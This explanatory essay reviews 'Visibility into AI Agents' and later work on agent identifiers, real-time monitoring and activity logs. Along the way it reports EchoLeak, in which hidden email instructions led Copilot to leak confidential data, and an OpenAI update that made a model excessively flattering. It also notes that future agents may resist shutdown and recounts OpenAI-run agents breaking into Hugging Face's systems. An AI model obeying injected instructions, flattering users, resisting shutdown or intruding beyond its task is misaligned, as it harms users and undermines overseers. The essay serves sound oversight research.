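# "Visibility into AI Agents" (2024): agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

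## What the paper argues and why it starts with deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world towards long-horizon goals with little human direction. Software that reads an inbox, decides which messages need a reply and sends the replies has much more agency than software that drafts an email for someone to check. When people hand work to agents, others may need to know about it, such as the bank receiving a payment or a job applicant whom an agent has turned down. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a system gave a particular output. A bank could know that an agent moved money, and for which customer, even if nobody knows why the agent chose that moment.

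The twelve authors, led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, presented the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper assesses three measures (identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs) and describes versions of each that range from light to intrusive. It contains no experiment. The authors want to set out options and prompt work on the harms these might do, above all to privacy. They say in both the introduction and the conclusion that they do not advocate immediate implementation.

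When the paper was written, agents were weak. Chan's blog summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, described systems that could create calendar events and run basic web searches but struggled to chain tasks together. By November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reports new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They do less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents are also now heavily used. The AI company Anthropic reports that people who work with its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week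 with it.

### Following one request

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon. The traveller is the user, and the company that runs the agent for the traveller is the deployer. The agent searches a booking site, picks a fare from the results and sends a purchase order. The booking site is a service provider, and it often takes such orders through an API, an interface for programs rather than people. Developers trained the underlying model or built other parts of the agent, such as the scaffolding, which is the code that gives the model memory, tools and a way to plan. A compute provider supplies the hardware. One company may fill several of these roles, and in early 2024 the main deployers were also developers.

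The deployer can see more than the traveller or the booking site, because everything the agent receives or sends passes through the deployer's systems. The traveller sees the instruction and whatever the agent reports back. The booking site receives the search and the purchase, but not the original instruction or any record of the hotel that the agent booked elsewhere a minute later, and its operator may not know that the customer is a machine.

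Chan and colleagues begin with deployers because a company that already handles all the inputs and outputs can label, watch or record them without first gaining access. They add that the most capable models were available only through deployers, and that using a deployer is usually more convenient than running a system at home. Agents that users run themselves need separate treatment. The authors also acknowledge that a deployer may choose not to collect or store inputs, out of respect for users' privacy.

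The argument is sound for a company that runs the whole agent. It is weaker for one that provides only a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which customers build their own agents, though *Visibility into AI Agents* counts such companies as deployers too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed usage study so far, shows the difference. Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. For agents that customers had built on its API, it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it could study only individual actions and the conversation history attached to them. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the results.

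In the flight example, the company with the full view may be a small travel start-up that rents its model from a large laboratory. A rule addressed to "the deployer" would apply to both firms, but the laboratory, which has the staff and money to comply, would know less about the trip.

### Five risks and the information each one needs

"Visibility into AI Agents" argues that agents differ from other AI systems because they can take the human out of the loop. An agent may perform several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. It is also less limited by what its user knows how to do. Chan and colleagues derive five risks from this, each requiring a different kind of information.

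The first risk the authors discuss is malicious use. A person without training could give an agent an entire harmful project that previously required expertise and time. The authors worry in particular about research agents that could help design biological or chemical weapons. Understanding the danger requires information about how people use agents and how those agents interact with outside systems. After an attack, investigators need to know who the user was.

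Overreliance on agents can arise without bad intent. People and institutions may turn to agents for legal or financial work because human help has become slower and more expensive by comparison. If the agent then malfunctions, a user without the relevant expertise may not notice, and switching it off may be too disruptive once other processes depend on it. Societies would need to know how much people rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified.

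Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which suggests that they had moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, rather than simply growing complacent. The approval rate doesn't show whether their trust was justified, because that depends on how many of the unapproved actions were mistakes. Software is also unusually easy to test, since users can run the code to see if it works, while a lawyer's client has no equivalent check.

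The third risk is delayed or diffuse harm. The paper's example is an agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens CVs, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and later analyses how well the recruits perform. If it is biased against some group of applicants, the bias is hard to detect, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and the company has performance data only on the people it hired, as assessed by the same agent. The bias can persist for years, and the worst of it may become apparent only when someone compares many companies that use agents for hiring. Such comparisons require long-term tracking, across many fields, of how much organisations use agents and for what.

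Groups of agents can also cause problems that no single agent would. "Visibility into AI Agents" cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs worsened a sudden fall in the stock market, and the possibility that many agents built on one model will share its weaknesses and fail together. Even a complete record of one agent's conduct would miss such problems, so the information collected has to cover interactions between agents.

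Finally, agents can create other agents. An agent might call copies of itself through an API or train a specialised helper. Each sub-agent can itself malfunction or be attacked, and may keep running after the first agent is stopped. In 2024 Chan and colleagues noted that no method existed for determining when an agent had created another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries, listed two "foundational" controls for this problem: a record of the full chain of agents behind a result, and identities specific enough to distinguish a sub-agent from an otherwise identical peer.

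The five demands call for different kinds of records rather than a single database. Tracing a weapons-maker requires a name, while detecting bias across an industry requires statistics from many firms but generally no users' names. Collecting each kind of information therefore has to be justified separately, by the particular risk it addresses.

### The comparison with human delegation

More generally, Chan and colleagues argue that people have always delegated tasks to others whom they could not watch all the time, and that institutions developed to narrow the gap in knowledge. Employers supervise staff and review their performance. Shareholders check on managers through financial audits, company reports and annual meetings. Citizens can consult government records and file freedom-of-information requests. Chan and colleagues regard such measures as a necessary part of governing anyone who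 acts on another's behalf, though they can be costly and intrusive, and see no reason to exempt AI agents.

Each of these arrangements, though, combines information with the power to act on it. An employer who reads a bad review can dismiss the employee. Directors owe legal duties to the company, shareholders can in some cases vote managers out, and citizens can vote out governments. How well the comparison holds therefore depends on whether similar powers exist for AI agents, as well as similar records.

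Kolt (2025), one of the paper's twelve authors, observes in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring finds problems but neither penalises nor prevents them, and finds that the usual penalties are mostly ill-suited to AI agents. Fines and prison deter people who care about money and freedom, but an AI agent does not by default care about either. Building agents that do care about their own money would create the conflict of interest that the law of delegation exists to control. The equivalent of dismissal is switching the agent off, which may be very expensive where important work depends on it, and which some future agents may resist. The law of delegation also developed to deal with disloyal humans, whereas AI agents often do harm because they are not competent at the task, and threatening them would not make them more competent.

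That is a serious objection to treating the agent as the employee. It has less force if the penalties fall on the people behind the agent. Kolt reaches this position, concluding that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. "Visibility into AI Agents" describes such a case, in which a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, traces the agent through its identifier, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down. The deployer matters here because it can stop the agent, which is arguably a better reason to start with deployers than how much they see.

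Some of this information is easy to produce, but a full account is hard. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public documents about AI agents, found clear evidence of monitoring or activity traces in 37 of them. Readers could often learn which tools an agent had and what it did with them. But a record that an agent called an outside service does not show who authorised the call, whether anyone checked the result, or what a person who disputes the result can do. The review treats describing an agent's actions as only the first half of accountability.

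Chan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that visibility is not sufficient by itself, because the people whom agents harm may lack the power to intervene even when they understand what happened. Chan also worries that agents will generate a great deal of data and that reacting to it slowly could do harm.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9% of survey respondents wanted lasting information or audit logs of what their agents did. One respondent, however, asked for agents confined to chosen folders and tools, so as not to have to pay attention all the time. For an agent with narrow permissions, such limits may well take less effort than monitoring. They would do little to prevent harm by the hiring agent, because its harmful decisions would all fall within its permissions.

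### Why testing before release is not enough

"Visibility into AI Agents" argues that even good testing before release is not enough, because the system in use can differ from the one the developer tested. Users and deployers train a model further, connect it to new tools, or add scaffolding that makes it better at pursuing goals. Two instances of the same system can also have different tools and instructions. For example, a developer might test a model that has no means of payment and find nothing wrong, and a customer might then connect it to a bank account.

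The paper had little usage data to support this argument, but Anthropic later supplied some. Most stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, though one would expect jumps when new models came out if the models' abilities alone had set the pace. Some of the change must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from users who trusted the product more or gave it harder work. This is the kind of shift the paper describes, and a test of the model before release would not have picked it up. However, the evidence comes from one company's coding product, and the longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January.

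The tests are still needed. They can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt, which records of use cannot, and Chan calls them useful but not a complete substitute. They are also getting harder to do well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

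In the paper, "deployed" agents include those that an organisation uses only internally. The authors had banks and cloud companies in mind, but by late 2026 the pressing case was the AI laboratories themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside that company. Newsroom America summarised the answer as possibly a factor of two. Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. The developer, deployer and user of such agents are the same company, and outsiders learn what that company agrees to release.

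## Agent identifiers, licence plates and aircraft tail numbers

An agent identifier would show the booking site in the flight example that its customer is an AI agent and, in stronger forms, which one. Watermarks already help identify AI-generated images, audio and text, but they don't suit a purchase order. Chan and colleagues therefore extend the idea to all of an agent's outputs, including requests to other companies' systems.

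### Three design choices

The deployer has to choose which outputs to mark, and Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on those that matter most. Any purchase would count, while a request for computing power might count only above a certain size. The flight agent's order would then carry an identifier, but its searches might not. Some output formats are harder to mark than others. An API request can carry the identifier in a header, a short line of text like those sent with all web traffic. An image would need a watermark, which a hostile user may be able to remove easily.

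Someone also has to decide who can see the identifier. When an agent makes a payment, the candidates include the bank, the seller and whoever runs the bank's API. Some of them may need it to fulfil existing duties, such as authenticating customers. Other agents may need to see it too, because problems between agents are hard to trace without a record of which ones dealt with each other.

An identifier can point to one particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The second kind is enough for a person who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, or for a government that wants to count how often agents operate in finance. It is little use to a booking site that needs to report which agent misbehaved. Unique identifiers for every instance are harder to build and may need cryptography to establish where an agent came from.

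### The agent card

A unique identifier is only a string of characters. Chan and colleagues call the information attached to it an "agent card", which has three parts.

One part covers the underlying system's evaluation results, the incidents it has caused, how its developers trained it, and which other models or components it depends on. Another describes the instance, including its tools, its permissions, how long it will run, and whether a person or another agent started it. The paper's appendix lists two versions of the agent's goal to record, the one the user specified and the one the system appears to be pursuing. The remaining part covers the people and companies involved, such as the user, the developers, the compute provider, and any humans the agent has dealt with.

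These parts would take very different amounts of work. A developer could write the description of the system once and reuse it for every customer. But the goal an agent "appears" to pursue can change during a task, so somebody would have to watch the agent to fill in that line. The authors accept that fuller cards are more intrusive and take more resources to analyse, and say that the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the activity.

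In the paper's scam case, the regulator would start from the records of the victims' payments, which include the agent's identifier. The regulator would then use the identifier to find the agent's card, which names the deployer to contact. If the card doesn't name the user, the deployer's account records might.

The trail depends on the design choices above. If the identifier shows only that an agent was involved, the trail ends at the bank. If the bank could not see the identifier or did not keep it, there is no trail. The paper also does not settle who would store the cards and answer the regulator's query.

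A follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), describes a harder version of the case, in which a hypothetical agent creates sub-agents, possibly through several deployers, and has each of them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. Because every ID links back to the agent that created the sub-agent, the police can follow the links to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the IDs might only save time, since police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, and that a careful scammer would choose deployers that don't issue IDs.

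The term "agent card" now also refers to other documents. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft technical specification, defines a "Signature Agent Card", which lets services that sign their web requests advertise their identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent cards" for its entries on commercial products, compiled from public information. The regulator could not use either kind of card to find out who was behind the scam, because neither describes one user's running agent.

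### From tail numbers to licence plates

Work published after *Visibility into AI Agents* has compared agent identifiers to vehicle registration, for two rather different purposes. The paper itself does not make this comparison.

*IDs for AI Systems* compares an ID for an AI system to an aircraft's tail number. Regulators and operators can use the tail number of a particular Boeing 747 to look up its maintenance and incident history when they judge whether it is safe. Some of this information is specific to that aircraft, and some applies to all 747s. An AI system's ID would contain a unique string, with one half identifying the system and the other the instance (roughly, one chat session), and would include or link to other information. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving that system,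 and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

Online services already recognise their customers by account or by API token, a kind of password for programs. Each token works at only one service, so if an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums, a forum that revokes the agent's token doesn't stop it from spamming the others. If all the forums saw the same ID, the deployer would receive several complaints about one agent and could shut it down. "Visibility into AI Agents" nevertheless recommends only limited experiments, in which a service might slow down agents without IDs but still let them in.

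*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) again compares agent IDs to aircraft tail numbers, and adds a comparison with licence plates to explain identity binding. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public, just as a licence plate does not show the driver's name to passers-by. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs legal redress. Binding can help even when the named person is not solely to blame. For example, if an employee's agent causes harm, the company and a manager who reviewed the agent's actions may share responsibility.

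In August 2026, Gillian Hadfield, a senior author of that paper, developed the idea further in a scheme described in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). The scheme came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would link it to its principal, the person or company it acts for. The agent would then receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little by itself, but someone with a grievance could ask the registry to trace it.

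The registry would also hold an "agent profile", similar to the agent card of 2024. It would list the models behind the agent, the tests they have undergone, the agent's principal, what the agent has authority to do, and who approved that authority. Checks would be optional and depend on the stakes. A booking site might ignore identity during a search, confirm that an identifier exists before selling a cheap ticket, and ask for proof of authority before selling an expensive one. A neutral party could hold sensitive details in escrow and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

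Hadfield and colleagues point out that the scheme needs no new law or government body, since companies could begin with existing standards. That makes it easy to start, but a scammer has no reason to register unless the services that the scam relies on require it.

The word "pairwise" is also in tension with the licence plate comparison, because a real licence plate is the same for everyone who sees it. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same person, so websites cannot match up their records. If agent identifiers worked like that, outside companies could not follow an ID from service to service as they now follow cookies, a danger that *IDs for AI Systems* describes. But the forums in the spam example could not tell that they were all dealing with one agent. Only the registry could make the connection. The 2026 proposal doesn't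 discuss whether an agent should have the same identifier everywhere or a different one for each service.

### Copies, forks and mergers

A licence plate belongs to one lasting object. An agent can split into separate versions, run as many identical copies or merge with another agent, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that any scheme must cope with this. It should work, they write, for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They want it to track an agent's genealogy but do not set out rules for doing so. *IDs for AI Systems* offers some:

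| What happens | What the deployer does with the ID |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | Issues a new ID |
| A user reopens a saved session | Keeps the old ID, or links a new one to it |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
| Several instances combine into one | Issues a new ID, linked to those of the parts |
| A user trains the model further | Changes the system half of the ID and links it to the old one |

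These rules cover only the copying that a deployer can see. A user who pastes the contents of an old session into a new one gets a new ID with no link to the old session. The deployer could look for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but the authors think such an invasive search may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

This problem weakens the comparison with licence plates less than the comparison with tail numbers. A plate is mainly used to find the person responsible, and one person can register a thousand copies of an agent as well as a single one. Tail numbers are mainly used to look up an aircraft's history, but an agent that made an expensive mistake on Monday can start again on Tuesday with a clean record, even with the same model and instructions. An incident database for the whole system partly solves this because its records apply to every copy, but it will miss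 faults that come from one user's instructions or tools.

Another response is to tie each identity to something that nobody can copy. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry whose two highest levels require a physical security chip or token that the manufacturer vouches for. Each accepted chip or token can support at most one identity, so a person who wanted a thousand identities at those levels would need about a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware could join at lower levels. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing there.

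Drake's scheme makes it costly to invent identities, but it lacks the most useful feature of a licence plate, a link to a responsible person. The scheme allows for human operators but doesn't require them, so an identifier might lead only to a chip. It also gives nobody the authority to revoke an identity. A website could still refuse to deal with the agent, but the regulator in the scam case would need some other way to find its owner.

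### Forged and borrowed identifiers

Identifiers that anyone can fake may be worse than none, because an innocent user could be blamed for what someone else's agent did. *IDs for AI Systems* considers three attacks.

An attacker could tamper with an ID on its way from the deployer to, say, the booking site, perhaps to remove an incident from the record. TLS, the encryption that secure websites already use, defends against this. An attacker could also spoof an ID by writing a new one and claiming that a reputable deployer issued it. Deployers can defend against spoofing by signing their IDs with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, ideally after a trusted third party has confirmed whose key it is.

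In instance spoofing, an attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for a different agent, like putting another car's plates on your own. To prevent this, the deployer has to bind the ID to the particular output, so that the check fails if someone attaches the ID to a different output. C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content come from, already uses this kind of binding.

A genuine ID can still contain bad information. When the paper was written in 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. The organisation that vouches for an agent may also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did no checking. A 2009 study found that websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

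Practical work on agent identifiers now includes signed web requests. The IETF standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) describes the general method. Meunier and Major (2026) adapt it for agents and other automated visitors in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which became an official IETF working-group draft in September 2026 but is not yet a standard.

The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a web address. When the agent sends a request, it signs parts of it with the matching private key and adds a header with the public key's address. The signed parts must include the site or page requested. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the matching private key signed those parts and that they have not been changed since. An attacker without the private key cannot sign in the company's name,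 but one who intercepts the whole request might be able to resend it until the signature expires.

This is a clear improvement on the older methods. A browser or program normally identifies itself with a "user-agent string", which anyone can copy. Sites also use lists of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, but an agent may run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company.

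Meunier and Major state, however, that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A company can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised" and is not designed to detect other clients.

The signature also doesn't identify a particular instance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website operators, the product's signed requests all give ChatGPT's web domain as the address. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator of a related product and notes that end users can control it. The signature is therefore closer to the company name on a delivery van than to the van's number plate. The booking site can confirm that ChatGPT sent the order, but unless the traveller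 has logged in, the site would have to ask OpenAI whose order it was.

Verifying signatures also takes work for the receiving site. SeatGeek, an online ticket seller, built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures and had to compare its results with those from Cloudflare's software to find the mistakes, some as small as an extra pair of quotation marks.

### What 30 products disclosed

The best count of how agents identify themselves comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used or commercially important products that can carry out general tasks with limited supervision. For each product they filled in 45 fields from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, up to the end of 2025, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They gave developers four weeks to correct the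 entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

For 21 of the products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Some of those products may do so anyway, since the Index records what companies publish. Providers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who build agents on them, so the practice may vary between customers.

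Seven products published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, together with home or local IP addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's. The comparison with vehicles is weakest here, because a car without plates stands out on the road, whereas an agent without an identifier can look like any other visitor. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, saying that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

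A Chrome-like string doesn't prove that an agent is disguising itself, though. Meunier and Major note that an agent may run on Chrome's underlying software and identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly. An agent that runs on the user's computer will also have the user's IP address. A signature would let such an agent keep its browser string and still identify itself, but only one of the 30 products, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

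The share of agent traffic that carried a signature may have been higher than one in 30, because the Index counts products and ChatGPT is among the most popular. The figures are also almost a year old, and the market has grown quickly. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare that requests from AI agents had increased by more than 1,700%. The signed browser in ChatGPT Work shows that OpenAI has continued the practice, but it is little evidence of what competitors do.

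Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The duty was due to start in August 2026, so it did not yet bind any of the 30 products when the Index was compiled. The duty requires only the weakest kind of identifier. As *IDs for AI Systems* points out, people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. The duty also covers only interactions with people, so it would not require the flight agent to identify itself to a booking site that takes orders automatically.

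## Real-time monitoring, activity logs and the privacy of records

An identifier can show the booking site that an agent placed an order. Stopping a bad order requires checking it before it goes through, and explaining it afterwards requires a record. Chan and colleagues treat these as two separate measures, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

"Visibility into AI Agents" uses a messaging app to illustrate the difference between real-time monitoring and activity logs. A moderation filter can delete a harmful message instantly without keeping a copy, while a chat log keeps all messages for later. A business that worries about its trade secrets may accept the filter but refuse the log. When the paper came out, some cloud companies already offered language models to some customers with automated abuse checks but no logging, although Google still kept records for 72 hours.

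### What a monitor can catch

Agents act too fast, and in too many places, for people to watch them all, so most monitoring has to be automatic. It also has to flag problems as they happen, so it can catch only those that are recognisable at the time. Chan and colleagues therefore think it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a block on sending out sensitive information. A monitor could stop the flight agent from spending more than 300 euros. It would probably miss the biased hiring agent, because each rejection looks ordinary by itself.

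A monitor could also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for example by making very large transactions or running many sub-agents. Neither is necessarily harmful, but either would make the agent's mistakes more damaging. The deployer could pause the agent until the user approves, and the user could ask for a person to review the pause.

Human review of alerts could become the bottleneck. Suppose ten out of every million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless actions. Reviewers would then get about 1,010 alerts per million actions, ten of them for harmful actions. Chan and colleagues leave the details of human review to other work.

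Some problems arise only among groups of agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could catch these by using agent identifiers to work out which agents interacted, and raising a flag when their combined activity passes a threshold. For example, a monitor might look for correlated price movements to detect sellers' agents that collude to keep prices high.

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, the covariance of two sellers' price changes divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when the prices rise and fall together. But two airlines' fares also rise together when fuel becomes more expensive, and agents built on the same model might react to the same news in the same way without communicating. Colluding sellers could also hold a high price steady, which leaves no price changes to correlate. A high correlation is therefore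 a reason to look at costs and any messages between the agents, rather than proof of collusion.

The two sellers may also use different deployers, neither of which can see the other's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. The messages are not public, but prices often are, so an outsider could at least calculate the correlation.

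This kind of monitoring also requires stored data. A filter can check each message without storing it, but enforcing a usage cap requires a running count, and detecting correlated prices requires a price history. Monitoring is therefore easier to separate from logging for simple filters than for the group behaviour that makes agents a new problem.

### How far the bank comparison holds

Chan and colleagues compare pausing an agent to a bank temporarily suspending an account when it suspects fraud. The comparison works well for an unexpected purchase. If the flight agent suddenly orders four business-class tickets, it has probably malfunctioned, and one question to the traveller would confirm whether it has.

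A bank can tell when a payment is out of character because it has years of the customer's transactions on record, but a deployer that has promised not to keep logs has no such history. Unusual behaviour is also a weaker sign of trouble with agents, because people use them partly to do things they have not done before.

Banks also have legal reasons to act, since they must check who their customers are, report suspicious transactions and, in many countries, refund payments that the customer did not authorise. A deployer that pauses too many agents annoys its own customers, while failing to pause one may harm a stranger. "Visibility into AI Agents" borrows the banks' technique without proposing equivalent duties for deployers. Asking the user for approval would also not stop a scam that the user is running, because the user would approve it.

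### What goes into a log, and for how long

An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the user's instructions and the results that outside services send back. It might also cover the agent's reasoning, its use of memory, or changes to the model itself. Chan and colleagues do not prescribe a level of detail. A deployer might keep only summaries or samples, or only actions above a certain importance, while a regulator might require a record of everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. As with agent cards, more detailed logs are more expensive to keep and reveal more about the user.

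Deployers and service providers would keep different logs. If an agent uses a booking site, for example, the deployer's log would show how the site's answers affected the rest of the agent's work. The site's own log would show what agents in general do to the site, and the site's operator already has a reason to keep one because it helps prevent abuse.

The main argument for keeping logs a long time is that some harms take a long time to appear. By the time the hiring agent's bias becomes visible, the company may have replaced the agent. If the replacement started with the same instructions and memory, an investigator would need to treat both agents' logs as one history. A company could instead delete the raw logs early and keep only statistics, such as rejection rates by sex and age. That would protect applicants better, but only if someone chose the right statistics in advance.

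Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, but not booking a holiday. Six months of logs would help a job applicant who complains promptly, but that is a short period for a bias that takes years to notice.

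These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Flight recorders and brokers' records

Chan and colleagues cite several rules, including American ones for flight recorders and securities brokers, to show that logging is common practice in other fields. They do not discuss the rules' details, which matter for the comparison.

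A cockpit voice recorder runs continuously and may erase older sound. After a serious accident, the operator must keep the recording for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. Investigators use it to find the cause, and the aviation regulator does not use it to fine pilots or take away their licences. This example supports recording before anyone knows what will go wrong, but not keeping everything for years. The limits on use are part of what the flight crew gets in return for being recorded at work.

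The rules for brokers are closer to what an agent log would require. A broker must record each customer order, including its terms and when it came in, and keep that record for at least three years and its main ledgers for six. An investigator can therefore compare what the customer asked for with what the broker did, which is also the main comparison to make when an agent makes a bad purchase. But brokers are regulated firms that handle a narrow kind of business, and their order records contain little about a client's life outside the account, while a general-purpose agent may read its user's entire inbox. The broker rules are therefore a good precedent for logging an agent's trades and purchases, but not for logging everything it reads.

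### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) specify more precisely what an investigator would want. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. For agents, they look for causes in the system (its training, built-in instructions and scaffolding), in the context (the task, tools and information the agent had), and in what they call cognitive errors. A cognitive error is a visible flaw in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a plan or carried it out. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

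Suppose a traveller asked an agent for a morning flight and got an evening one. The user's prompt would show whether the request was clear, and the booking site's response would show whether any morning flights were available. A log from the scaffolding might show that the code cut the list of flights short before passing it to the model. If the model saw the full list, its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, might show that it misread a departure time. Such traces are useful for finding the causes of errors, but they do not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

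Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should contain and what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report should name the exact version of the system, describe its tools, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep the complete logs, along with details such as the contents of the shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Investigators may also need to rerun the agent under the same conditions, which requires the same model version and settings. In severe cases, they may need access to the model's internal workings.

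EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why these records are valuable. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but it is unclear from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first fault requires better separation of emails from commands, while the second is a problem in how the model responds to commands it should refuse. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and its reasoning to determine which fault occurred.

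Full access to records does not guarantee an explanation of what went wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering. Even with all its own records, the company could only hypothesize that several changes that had looked good individually had combined badly.

Companies often keep less data than Ezell and colleagues recommend. In 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a thorough investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Such rules are a partial answer at best, because a hidden instruction in an email can hijack an agent just as easily when its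 user is honest. They also suggest longer retention when an agent handles money or weapons-related material, which better matches the risk.

Users themselves may see little of what an agent does. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index gave detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. A company may, however, store much more than its users can see.

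### How two companies traced one breach

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion by correlating signals across its security data, then used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face knew the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model it used or who was running it.

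OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains how the two companies made the connection. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Nothing linked this activity to Hugging Face until the next day, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI system. On July 21, OpenAI publicly said that its models were behind the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

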